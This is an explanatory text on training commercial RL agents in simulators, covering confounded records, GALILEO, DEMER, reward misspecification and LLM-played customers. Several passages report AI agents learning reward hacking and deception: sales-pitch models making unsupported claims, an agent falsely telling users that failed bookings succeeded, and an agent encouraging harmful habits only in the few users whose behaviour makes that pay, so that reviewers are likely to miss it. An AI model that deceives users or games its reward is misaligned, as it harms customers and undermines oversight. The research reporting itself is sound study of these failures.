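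This rule makes the height almost redundant, because anyone who knows the push can work out that y is about 62.5 − 15a. Two formulas for the next height then fit the records about equally well:

$$y' = y + a \qquad\text{and}\qquad y' = 62.5 - 14a.$$

At a height of 32.5, the controller pushes with strength 2, and both formulas put the ball at 34.5. For a push of 3 from the same height, the true formula gives 35.5 and the false one gives 20.5. In the experiment, an ordinary neural network learned the false relationship and predicted that harder pushes would lower the ball.

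A simulator can mislead a shop that looks only one step ahead, even though errors then have no time to compound. The simulator's error is small for the actions the controller usually takes and large for the others, so even a search for the best single push goes in the wrong direction. The simulation lemma does not rule this out, because it assumes a small error for every action.

### Giving unusual records more weight

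When the records include the confounder, the standard remedy is *inverse propensity weighting*. It divides each record's weight by the probability that the old policy would have taken the action it took. In the coupon example with loyalty recorded, a loyal customer with a coupon counts ten times, because the shop sent coupons to only a tenth of loyal customers. The estimated purchase rates become

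$$\frac{65/0.1 + 180/0.9}{2000} = 42.5\% \text{ with a coupon}, \qquad \frac{540/0.9 + 10/0.1}{2000} = 35\% \text{ without},$$

and the difference is the correct 7.5 points.

These weights make the records resemble those of a policy that chooses at random. An agent in training tries many different policies, though, and each leads to its own mix of situations. Chen and colleagues therefore train the model M against the policy β that would make its predictions look worst:

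$$\min_{M}\;\max_{\beta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,a,x')\sim \text{log}}\left[\frac{\rho^{\beta}(x,a)}{\rho^{\mu}(x,a)}\;\ell_M(x,a,x')\right].$$

Here x, a and x′ are the recorded state, action and next state, and ℓ_M is the model's prediction error on that record. The fraction compares how often β and the old policy μ would produce this state and action in reality. This adversarial policy only reweights existing records, whereas Dann and colleagues' error-seeking agent collected new data where the simulator was wrong.

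Nobody can run β on real customers to see what happens, so the researchers' algorithm, GALILEO, approximates the weights. It first trains an imitation of the old policy and runs it in the current model to produce artificial records. One network, a discriminator, learns to tell real transitions from artificial ones. Another does the same using only the states and actions, so that GALILEO can discount differences unrelated to the predicted outcome. GALILEO gives real records more weight if the model reproduces them badly or if their outcomes are very random. It also rewards the model for artificial records that pass as real, then repeats the cycle.

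In the ball example, the false formula fits worst on the few records where the push deviated from the rule, so giving those records extra weight helps the model find the true formula. The researchers tested this in simulated tasks of the same type, varying how often the old policy deviated from its rule and by how much. The table gives the prediction error over the whole range of pushes, where the normal range is roughly 0 to 4.

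| Random deviations in the old policy | Ordinary model | Inverse propensity weighting | GALILEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1, in every decision | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Up to 1, in 5% of decisions | 5.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Up to 0.05, in every decision | 23.6 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Up to 0.05, in 5% of decisions | 37.5 | 32.0 | 6.2 |

The last row is impressive because GALILEO had so little to learn from. Its results on simulated robots were weaker. When trained on records of a mediocre controller for HalfCheetah, a running robot, GALILEO had an error of 0.4 on those records and 2.3 on an expert controller's records. An ordinary model's error on the expert's records was 3.3. The researchers then trained agents in the learned models without safeguards against agents exploiting the models' errors. No model produced a reasonable policy over the usual 1,000 steps. Over 10 to 40 steps, agents from GALILEO's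 models averaged 51 on a scale where 100 is the score of an agent trained in the true environment, and agents from ordinary models averaged 21. The HalfCheetah agents stood still or ran backwards whichever model they were trained in.

### Paying couriers to accept orders

Chen and colleagues also applied GALILEO to a large food-delivery platform, where the records had the same flaw as the coupon table. The platform adds an allowance to couriers' pay at certain times of day, for example 50 cents on top of $2. Human experts had set higher allowances when couriers were scarce, so in the records high allowances went with few completed orders. Ordinary models fitted to these records predicted that larger allowances would reduce the supply of couriers in almost all of the six cities, and an agent trained on such a model would cancel every allowance.

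GALILEO's models predicted that a higher allowance would increase supply in all six cities. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model can get the direction of an effect right and its size badly wrong. The team ran a better test in one city, where it assigned allowances at random and ranked cases by the predicted effect. The allowance had a larger effect on the cases GALILEO ranked highest, while the ordinary model's ranking did not help identify these cases.

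The team then searched GALILEO's models for the best allowance schedule and tested it on real couriers. They split each city at random into two parts, kept the experts' schedule in one, used the new schedule in the other, and compared how each part changed between the 10 days before the trial and its 14 days. The share of orders that a courier accepted within five minutes rose by between 0.14 and 1.63 percentage points more under the new schedule, with a median of 0.34. Chen and colleagues list these gains without margins of error, so the smallest could be noise. The comparison also shows only that the whole system beat human experts, because nobody tried the ordinary model's schedule on real couriers.

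In earlier work, a partly overlapping team took the same approach to bonuses for individual orders at Meituan, a Chinese delivery platform whose freelance couriers can refuse orders. According to *A Framework for Multi-stage Bonus Allocation in meal delivery Platform* (2022), Meituan had to cancel several hundred thousand orders a day because nobody accepted them. The framework predicted how a bonus changes the chance that a courier accepts an order, then divided a limited budget among orders.

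Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) added the adversarial weighting in *Learning De-Biased Environment Models for Delivery Incentive Policy Optimization*. Their model predicts whether a courier will accept an order and how long the delivery will take. A solver then finds the bonus and time limit that the model predicts would have been best for each past order within the budget. A neural network learns to reproduce the solver's choices from what the platform can observe at the time, so it can set bonuses in real time.

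In live A/B tests, the complaint rate fell by 9 percent. Complaints are a useful check because they come from real customers and the model wasn't built to predict them. But the solver still maximises a score computed by the model, so it can exploit any errors that remain after the weighting. The tests also don't separate the benefit of the weighting from that of the solver and the network.

### Modelling a hidden cause

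Weighting by recorded features can't correct for a confounder that is missing from the records. Shang, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Environment Reconstruction with Hidden Confounders for Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation*, tried to model the missing confounder. They worked with Didi Chuxing, a Chinese ride-hailing company that recommends a programme to each driver every day to help them complete more orders. Drivers also respond to things the company doesn't record, such as special events.

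The method, DEMER, represents this situation with three neural networks. One acts as the platform and recommends programmes, one acts as the driver, and one as the hidden factor. The hidden network receives the recorded state and the recommendation, and the driver network receives both of these plus the hidden network's output. The records contain no examples of what the hidden network should output, so DEMER trains it jointly with the driver network. A discriminator learns to distinguish their combined behaviour from that of real drivers, and the networks learn to make this harder.

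The comparison method, MAIL, was used to build Virtual Taobao and has no hidden network. In an artificial test with known rules, DEMER recovered the platform's and the driver's rules more accurately than MAIL. The rules MAIL recovered were most distorted where the hidden factor had the strongest effect.

However, the hidden factor in this test was a fixed function of recorded quantities, and DEMER's hidden network takes only recorded quantities as inputs. Loyalty in the coupon example is different, because a loyal customer and one at risk can have identical records. If the records contained only the bottom row of that table, DEMER would learn the same 24.5 and 55 percent as any other well-fitted model, since its driver and hidden networks together have to match those figures. DEMER's extra structure may help a model fit complicated behaviour, but it can't distinguish loyal customers from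 those at risk when their records are identical.

In the Didi data, a model that fit new records better also simulated completed orders worse. An ordinary model of drivers' responses assigned a higher likelihood to new records than MAIL did (a log-likelihood of 18.0 against 14.5). But when the researchers simulated completed orders over time, the ordinary model's trend had a correlation of −0.02 with the real one, compared with 0.81 for MAIL and 0.79 for DEMER. For drivers' income, DEMER had a higher correlation than MAIL (0.86 against 0.79).

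The researchers then trained a policy in DEMER's simulator and ran A/B tests in three cities, randomly assigning each city's drivers to the new policy or the company's existing one. Drivers under the new policy completed 11.7 percent more orders and earned 8.7 percent more. However, the two groups may have competed for the same passengers, in which case some of the extra orders would otherwise have gone to the control group. The tests also compared the new policy with the existing one instead of one trained with MAIL, so they don't show that modelling the hidden factor caused the improvement.

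### What random offers fix

A company can avoid confounding by choosing some offers at random and recording the probability of each choice. Loyal customers are then as likely to get a coupon as those at risk, even if the company can't tell them apart. The home-decor retailer's small group on random coupons serves this purpose, and Virtual Taobao also used randomly collected records.

A randomized experiment can lose a shop few sales. Suppose a shop has 40,000 customers in the same proportions as before, picks 5 percent of them at random, and tosses a coin for each to decide who gets a coupon. About 1,000 customers get a coupon and 1,000 don't, which is enough to estimate the 7.5-point effect with a standard error of about 2.2 points. On average, 38.75 percent of customers in the experiment buy, compared with 39.75 percent under the old policy, so the shop loses about 20 purchases.

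The table of GALILEO's errors also suggests that a model learns more from a few large random deviations than from constant small ones. Even the ordinary model had an error of only 5.9 when the old policy deviated widely in 5 percent of decisions, compared with 23.6 when it deviated slightly in every decision.

Weighting also depends on knowing the probabilities. A company that didn't randomise has to estimate them, and with a poor estimate, weighting can make predictions worse. Chen and colleagues ran a test that combined real cancer patients' data with artificial treatment outcomes. In one version with mild selection, inverse propensity weighting had an error of 6.6, compared with 0.4 for the ordinary model. The researchers suspect that they had estimated the probabilities with the wrong type of distribution.

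Even if the shop assigned coupons at random, it still couldn't identify its loyal customers. It would learn that coupons help by 7.5 points on average, but it couldn't target the customers who gain 10 points instead of 5 unless some recorded feature separates them. Random daily choices also provide little data on long campaigns. If a shop picks one of five coupons at random each day, the chance that a given customer gets the best one 30 days in a row is about one in 10²¹. To measure the effect of a month-long campaign, the shop would have to assign some customers to a fixed policy for the whole month.

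### What no weighting can recover

If the old policy never took an action, there are no records of it to weight. Suppose 35 percent of customers buy without a discount and 42.5 percent buy with 20 percent off, and the shop wants to try 40 percent off. A straight line through the two figures predicts 50 percent, while a curve that levels off after 20 percent off predicts 42.5 percent. Both fit the records perfectly, so the simulator's prediction depends on the shape its designers built in. GALILEO's theory assumes that the old policy had some chance of taking every action in every state. The algorithm adds a little randomness to its imitation of the old policy to satisfy this assumption, but that doesn't provide any data on how real customers respond to actions the old policy never took.

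The records often have gaps where a company most needs a prediction. *A General Framework for Budgeted Threshold Incentives on Request* (2026) describes courier campaigns that pay a reward for completing, say, 40 deliveries in a week and a larger one for 55. The rules change from campaign to campaign, and the most important campaigns fall on holidays and in severe weather, when records are scarcest. The records also lack reactions the old policy never provoked, such as changes in market prices when an advertiser starts bidding differently.

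An unrecorded cause creates a different problem, because shops where coupons have opposite effects can produce the same records. In the shop with loyal and at-risk customers, coupons raise sales. In another shop, all customers are alike and find coupons so irritating that purchases fall from 55 to 24.5 percent. If neither shop records loyalty, their logs look the same, and a data scientist cannot tell which shop they came from, however the logs are weighted.

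The records do set limits on the coupon's average effect. Half the customers got a coupon, and 24.5 percent of them bought. If the others had got one, anywhere between none and all of them might have bought, so the purchase rate with coupons for everyone lies between 12.25 and 62.25 percent. By the same reasoning, the rate with no coupons lies between 27.5 and 77.5 percent. The average effect of a coupon could therefore be anything from a loss of about 65 percentage points to a gain of about 35.

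The shop needs a further assumption to narrow this down without an experiment. Suppose an email fault stopped all coupons to a random half of its customers for a week. In that half, 35 percent would buy, compared with 39.75 percent in the other half, where the old policy sent coupons to one customer in two. If the fault affected purchases only by stopping coupons, then a coupon raised the purchase rate of the customers the old policy would send one to by 4.75 / 0.5 = 9.5 percentage points, which is the correct figure.

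Researchers who study real platforms also look for extra information of this kind. *Faster deliveries and smarter order assignments for an on-demand meal delivery platform* (Mao, 2025) uses drivers' experience and local knowledge to deal with possible confounding when estimating whether late deliveries discourage customers from using a Chinese meal platform. Such methods depend on assumptions that purchase records alone usually can't confirm. They may also answer a narrower question than an agent needs answered. The email fault shows how coupons affect the customers who normally get them, but not how the 900 loyal customers who got none would respond.

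## How does a reward function come to pay for the wrong behaviour?

Suppose a shop removes the confounding from its records and builds a simulator whose customers respond to every coupon exactly as real ones do. Training can still produce a policy that loses money, because the agent maximises whatever score the shop chooses.

In an invented example, a sale earns the shop $20 before any discount, and a $15 discount raises the chance that a customer buys from 0.20 to 0.30. If the reward function gives the agent one point per sale and omits the cost of the discount, sending the discount raises the expected reward by half. Expected profit, however, falls from 0.20 × 20 = $4.00 per customer to 0.30 × (20 − 15) = $1.50. This happens even though the simulated customers behave exactly as real ones would, and an A/B test that counted sales would also show the new policy as an improvement.

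Now suppose the reward is profit, which is what the shop wants, but the simulated customers respond too strongly to discounts and buy with probability 0.85 when they get one. The discount appears to earn 0.85 × 5 = $4.25, so the agent sends it, and with real customers the shop again earns $1.50. The shop ends up with the same bad policy in both cases, but each needs a different fix. Subtracting costs corrects a reward that counts sales, and making the simulated customers more realistic corrects their over-eagerness, but neither change solves the other problem.

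A reward that includes costs gives some protection against errors in the simulator, but much less when the discount is small. The $15 discount looks profitable only if simulated customers buy with a probability above 4/5 = 0.80, nearly three times the real figure. For a $5 discount, the threshold is 4/15, or about 0.27. If real customers would buy with probability 0.25, this discount loses money too, but a simulator that puts the probability at 0.28 would make it look profitable.

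To find out what went wrong, the shop can test the trained policy on a small group of real customers and measure both the reward and the profit. If the reward is as high as in the simulator but profit has fallen, the reward is incomplete. If the reward is lower than in the simulator, the simulated customers are unrealistic.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, between a flawed reward signal and a learning environment with bugs or missing constraints. It calls the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment together specify the task. For example, if simulated customers never return products, one engineer may complain that the reward ignores refunds and another that the customers are unrealistic. Both are right, and the agent will learn to sell products that real people return.

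### When a proxy is safe to maximise

*Reward hacking* is the general name for what happens when an agent maximises an imperfect proxy reward and does badly by the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Take two reward functions with expected returns J₁ and J₂, and a set of policies the agent might use. The pair is *hackable* if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

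$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In the discount example, π sends no discount and π′ sends one. J₁ counts sales and J₂ counts profit. Switching from π to π′ raises sales from 0.20 to 0.30 but lowers profit from $4.00 to $1.50, so the pair of reward functions is hackable.

An incomplete reward isn't always hackable. In an example from the paper, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values all three equally. If the reward covers only the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms improves the robot's score and leaves the owner worse off. If the reward covers only the attic, the robot scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would rather have those two cleaned. In this example, an omission is harmless as long as the rooms left out are together worth no more than any single room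 included. The discount fails a similar comparison because it adds 0.10 × 20 = $2.00 of sales per customer, which the reward includes, and costs 0.30 × 15 = $4.50, which the reward omits.

But the robot has only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. A neural network can usually assign any probability to each action, so it has infinitely many. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all such policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank the policies identically or one gives every policy the same value, which leaves the agent nothing to learn from it.

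A coin flip shows why the condition is so strict. Suppose one policy has the best score on both the true reward and the proxy, with 10 points on each, and another has the worst, with 0 on each. A shop that flips a coin once and then follows one of the two can expect 5 points on each. A third policy that scores 6 on the true reward and 4 on the proxy is better than the coin flip, but the proxy ranks it lower, so the pair is hackable. To rule this out, every policy has to lie equally far between worst and best on both scales, and then the two scales give the same ranking. The full proof also covers policies that don't flip a coin at the start.

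The theorem still applies if we consider only policies with nearly the highest proxy score, but not if we consider only a finite list of policies. For any true reward and any finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, there is some proxy that ranks the policies differently but is still informative and unhackable. A shop that uses a simulator to choose among ten fixed discount policies may therefore be able to use a rougher score than one that trains a neural network.

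The researchers admit that the definition is very strict. It counts a pair as hackable even if training would never find the offending policies, and they stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. The theorem also compares two rewards in the same environment, so it covers incomplete scores but not unrealistic customers. The definition is easy to extend to that case by using the simulator's return J_s as one score and the real return J_r as the other.

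### Sudden failures in larger agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of how often training finds the harmful policies. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulators, which covered motorway traffic, the response to COVID, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained agents of different sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward separately. The true reward dropped with five of the nine proxies. In four of those five cases it dropped suddenly, because networks above a certain size behaved in a qualitatively different way.

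In one traffic task, the agent controls cars that have to merge from a ramp onto a busy road. The true goal includes short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the cars on the main road, which far outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to make room. But the average journey got much longer because the people on the ramp were stuck there.

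A company that tried this proxy on a small agent first would have seen nothing wrong. Checking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward wouldn't have helped much either, because it was strongly positive in most of the tasks. A shop may find that clicks and profit rise and fall together in its records, but those records only cover policies it has already used.

One of the Riverraid experiments shows the same pattern as the earlier table of discounts, where simulated profit kept rising after real profit had begun to fall. The true reward was for staying alive while flying smoothly, but the proxy gave too little weight to smoothness. During training, the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell. In another version, the proxy rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level.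 A complete reward function would not have removed the bug, because it was an error in the simulator. With the same proxy, though, larger agents typically flew better and also scored more game points, which were the true reward.

Pan and colleagues built their proxies to be flawed, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often companies' reward functions fail. None of the simulators contained customers. The nearest commercial case they cite is YouTube, where emphasizing watch time harmed user satisfaction.

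### Users who stay for variety

A team at the online retailer JD.com, whose app shows customers an endless feed of products, tried to avoid an incomplete reward. In *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Xia and colleagues (2019) argue that clicks alone are a poor measure of the feed's quality. Their algorithm, FeedRec, maximises a weighted sum of clicks, how far the user scrolls, and how soon she returns. The term for returning is β/v, where v is the number of days between visits and β is a constant.

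They first tested FeedRec on 1,000 simulated users and 5,000 simulated items, each described by ten topic weights. A user's chance of clicking on an item depends on how well it matches her interests. Her decision to keep scrolling depends only on E, a measure of how varied the recommended items have been, and so does the time until she returns. The researchers tried two versions of this rule:

$$P(\text{stay}) = aE + b \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{stay}) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(E-\mu)^2}{\sigma}\right),$$

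with a > 0. Under the linear rule, more variety always keeps users longer. Under the other, they stay longest at a moderate level of variety, μ. FeedRec moved towards the most varied lists under the linear rule and towards moderately varied ones under the other.

This is a fair test of the algorithm, which is how the researchers present it, because they knew the right answer in advance. It can't show how much variety real people want, because the agent found what the researchers had assumed. They took the idea that variety pleases users from earlier work, and they note that nobody had established how much is best.

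A shop that assumes the wrong rule could lose many users. Let E run from 0 to 1, and suppose the shop trains its agent under the linear rule with a = 0.4 and b = 0.5. The agent learns to choose E = 1, where the rule predicts that 90 percent of users will stay after each item. If real users follow the other rule with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, only 37 percent will. The reward is reasonable, since most shops do want people to stay and come back, but the simulated users make it too easy to earn because whether they stay doesn't depend on whether the items suit them. If the reward measured only scrolling, an agent could fill the feed with unwanted products from all ten topics.

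Zou and colleagues also trained FeedRec on 15 days of JD.com's records, alongside a second network that learned from those records to simulate users. They tested it on the next two days by off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform from data collected under an old one. When the reward was clicks alone, the estimates were 2.6 clicks per visit and 7.0 days until users returned. When the reward was a quick return alone, they were 3.7 clicks and 3.9 days. The combined reward did best, with 4.0 clicks and the same 3.9 days.

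The agent that maximised clicks got fewer clicks than the agent that ignored them and tried to bring users back. This supports using a broader reward, but the evidence is indirect because no real user saw FeedRec's recommendations. Two days is also a short window for judging a return time of four days.

### Rare purchases

A purchase is usually a better sign of success than a click, but it happens much less often. In RetailSynth, the grocery simulator, the rarity of purchases affects both the simulator and the agents. Xia and colleagues first calibrated the simulator to public grocery data, so that about half the customers visited the shop at each time step and a visitor's chance of buying a given product was about 3 percent. For each of the four decisions in a shopping trip, the gap between the simulated and real cumulative distributions stayed below 0.2.

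For the coupon experiments, the researchers wanted more purchases and less computation, so they raised the chance of a visit to about 90 percent and cut the catalogue from 26,176 products to 2,514. These changes are reasonable for a benchmark, but the simulator's close match to real grocery shopping was found under the earlier settings. The agents trained on customers who visited the shop far more often than under those settings.

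Even then, each customer bought only a few of the products. The agents had to use purchases that depend heavily on chance to learn which coupon to send. The table compares the agents over 20 time steps with a policy that hands out coupons at random. The random policy's result is 1 in every column.

| Policy | Revenue | Customers retained | Discounts redeemed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coupons | 1.12 | 0.90 | none |
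| Two linear methods (LinTS, LinUCB) | 1.26 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Neural Boltzmann | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| PPO | 1.26 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| DQN | 0.96 | 1.05 | 1.71 |

The linear methods and Neural Boltzmann optimize only the immediate revenue from each coupon, while PPO and DQN optimize revenue over the whole period. Neural Boltzmann and DQN both use a neural network to predict what each coupon will bring in, and both earned less than sending no coupons.

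Xia and colleagues suggest that these two networks overfitted the sparse rewards. To see how that can happen, suppose one customer in 50 buys something in a given week and spends $50, so average revenue is $1 per customer, and a coupon has no effect. If 1,000 customers get the coupon and 1,000 don't, chance will typically make the groups' averages differ by about $0.30. A flexible model may divide the same people into 20 types, each with 50 customers who got the coupon and 50 who didn't. Chance differences are then about $1.40, more than the average customer spends. Coupons will seem to raise spending in some types and lower it in others, and the agent will act on those apparent effects.

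This would be sampling error, like PPO's losses when it had fewer customers to train on, but it is only a possible explanation. The researchers didn't check whether the two networks do better when purchases are more common, and they tried only 20 combinations of settings for each method, which may not have been enough for DQN.

The agents that did well also made odd choices. Customers who care little about price brought in nearly 50 percent more revenue than the others, and a large discount is wasted on them. One of the linear methods still gave them a 50 percent discount almost 10 percent of the time. PPO made similar mistakes, so Xia and colleagues blame the training data and customer features more than the choice of algorithm.

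DQN's result also shows that which agent looks best depends on how the agents are scored. DQN gave away 71 percent more in discounts than the random policy and earned the least revenue, but it kept the most customers, so a retailer that judged the agents by retention would have picked it. Revenue is also an incomplete measure, because it ignores what the goods cost the shop. The researchers would deploy PPO, which matched the linear methods' revenue with smaller discounts.

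Because purchases are rare, designers may also be tempted to reward something more frequent, such as clicks or adding an item to the basket. The agent then gets plenty of feedback, but its reward doesn't depend on whether anyone buys anything.

### Sales pitches that win by misleading

A reward for sales can also omit whether the agent told customers the truth in its messages. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions. They instructed the models to stay true to the descriptions. For each of 1,024 products, a model wrote two pitches, and 20 simulated customers chose the product they would rather buy. GPT-4o-mini played the customers based on short biographies, some of which described film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

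One training method taught the model to imitate the pitches that most customers chose. The other also taught it to predict the customers' comments on the two pitches. The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new products, and GPT-4o checked every pitch for unfair or deceptive claims.

| Model and training | Share of contests won | Deceptive pitches before | Deceptive pitches after |
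|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, though the product description doesn't mention silicone.

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama trained on winning pitches and the deception figure from Llama trained on comments as well. The 14 percent is a relative increase, from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches, or about three more deceptive pitches in a thousand. GPT-4o judged each set of pitches three times. In two rounds, the rate for this model was 2.54 percent both before and after training, so the whole increase comes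 from the other round. Qwen's pitches became more deceptive with almost no gain in sales, which doesn't fit the idea that deception was a side effect of selling more.

Other results are stronger. When El and Zou gave the simulated customers demographic profiles instead of biographies, Llama's rate of deceptive pitches with the second training method rose from 2.44 to 3.58 percent, and it was higher in all three rounds. They also trained the models to write social media posts about news articles. Qwen's share of posts with invented figures rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, but Llama's fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent. Training on simulated audiences can evidently increase false claims, but the effect was small for sales pitches and depends on the model, the task and the audience.

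The researchers then tested whether the sales gain held with people. In an online survey, 38 participants compared Llama's pitches for 49 products from before and after training, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent), close to the 55.9 percent in simulation. The statistical test treats the 925 answers as independent, though each person gave about 25 of them, so the result is somewhat less certain than the test suggests.

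Simulated customers and real people both preferred the trained model's pitches, which suggests that the simulated customers were not the main problem. The score didn't account for anything that happens after the choice. Neither group received a watch case and found out what it was made of, so nobody sent one back or left a bad review. El and Zou think that training on feedback from real users might reduce the problem, since real users know other things about the world and can punish invented claims. The survey doesn't show that false claims won the contests, because GPT-4o detected none in most of the preferred pitches.

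### Lying about a failed booking

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence of an agent learning to deceive customers. In one of its tasks, a user asks the agent to book a flight, a hotel, a restaurant table or event tickets. The booking tool returns an error, which the user can't see. The language model Llama-3-8B plays both the agent and the user, and rates the agent's messages from the user's point of view. After each round of conversations, training makes the agent more likely to write messages like the best-rated ones and less likely to write messages like the worst-rated ones.

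Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about an error, so the agent learned to tell them that a failed booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. At other times it carried on as if it had never tried to book. The model had safety training and almost always behaved well in this task at first, but harmful behaviour appeared across the tasks within a few rounds.

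The reward was incomplete in much the same way as in the sales experiment. A user who wrongly believes she has a ticket is pleased when she rates the agent, and becomes furious only later, at the airport. A score like τ-bench's, which compares the final database with the correct one, would at least remove the incentive to lie, because a false confirmation doesn't change the database. Measurements of simulated users show that such scores can still disagree with human ratings.

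In a second task, users describe personal problems such as gambling or drinking. The researchers made some of them "gameable", meaning they reward the agent for encouraging the habit, while the rest prefer sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the agent learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them. That policy earns the most reward, because encouraging everybody would displease the other 98 percent. If the agent misbehaves with exactly 2 percent of users, somebody who reads 20 random conversations has about a two in three chance of missing it. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity also showed no difference between this agent and the original model.

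Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75 percent of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before the agent learned from them often helped. In the booking task, the filter stopped the agent from falsely claiming success, but the agent then learned to steer users away from booking altogether, which the filter was less likely to catch.

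Williams and colleagues did not test real users, and they wrote the simulated ones to be open to exploitation. The booking task was also unusually harsh, since the error message included an instruction not to suggest a booking after an error, which left the agent few honest ways to please anyone. The researchers argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users give feedback like this, because the agent can find them. That is plausible for the booking task, where no user can see the failed tool call, but harder to judge for the other tasks. In a third task, where users ask whether they should try something harmful, the researchers found Llama-3-8B's simulated ratings too unrealistic and used GPT-4o-mini instead.

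## How closely do customers played by language models resemble real ones?

The most direct way to check how realistic simulated customers are is to put real people in their place and leave everything else unchanged.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University did this with all 165 retail and airline tasks in τ-bench for *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). They recruited 451 adults living in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each participant read the instruction that a language model would normally get and played the customer it described in a chat with an agent built on GPT-5.2. Participants ended the chat when they thought the task was finished, then answered a survey about the agent. Three separate groups each covered every task, producing 495 conversations. The researchers also had 31 language models play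 the same customers with the same agent.

### The User-Sim Index

The researchers summarise the results in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six components. Four of them describe how customers behave:

- communication style, such as the share of messages that are very short, polite or contain a dash
- information, such as how much the customer says in her first two messages and how many order numbers and similar details she gives
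- clarification, such as how often she sounds unsure, asks what the agent means or pushes back
- reaction to errors, meaning how often she shows emotion, accuses the agent or changes her request

A program counts these things, mostly by matching words and patterns. If M is the simulator's average on one measure and H is the average for people, the program compares them with the Dice coefficient:

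$$\mathrm{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}.$$

For example, 29.0 percent of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0 percent of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's Dice coefficient for this measure is therefore 100 × 2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0) = 6.7. Politeness appeared in 49.0 percent of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3 percent of people's, which gives a coefficient of 47.6. The score for each behavioural component is the mean of its Dice coefficients.

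The coefficient depends only on the ratio of M to H, so rare habits count as much as common ones. On a subset of 50 tasks, people asked clarifying questions in 0.8 percent of their messages. A simulator that never asks one would score zero on that measure, though the difference would affect few agents. The coefficient also compares averages, so a group of mildly polite customers can match a mix of very polite and rude ones.

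The fifth component compares how often the agent succeeds. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, find the difference at each level between the agent's success rate with the simulator and with people, and average the differences, weighted by the number of tasks. This is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The sixth component uses the mean absolute error (MAE) between a model's survey answers and people's, on scales converted to run from 0 to 1. Writing D₁ to D₄ for the behavioural components, the index is

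$$\mathrm{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big[D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\mathrm{ECE}) + 100(1-\mathrm{MAE})\big].$$

People scored 92.7 out of 100 because the three groups of participants differed from each other, so 92.7 is a realistic ceiling for the simulators. The table shows some of the simulators, and its ratings column gives 100(1 − MAE).

| Customer played by | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | ECE | Ratings | Index |
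|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 0.081 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 0.119 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 0.111 | 73.7 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 0.172 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 0.096 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 0.101 | 75.1 | 61.7 |
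| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 0.081 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 and still fell 16.7 points short of people. Communication style accounts for 42 percent of that shortfall, ratings for 23 percent, and the agent's success rate for less than 4 percent. A company that mainly wants its agent to process refunds correctly may not care much about differences in communication style, such as how many dashes the customers use.

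The index may also miss serious faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) planted faults in simulated users, for instance by telling them to approve broken work or to reveal all their requirements at the start, and checked whether various measures gave the faulty users lower scores. With the Carnegie Mellon study's behavioural index, the probability that a normal group outscored a faulty one was between 44 and 61 percent, even when every conversation in the faulty group had the fault. Chance would give 50 percent. Results this close to chance are hard to dismiss, although these users were building things like web apps with an agent instead of asking for refunds, and the paper was proposing its own measure.

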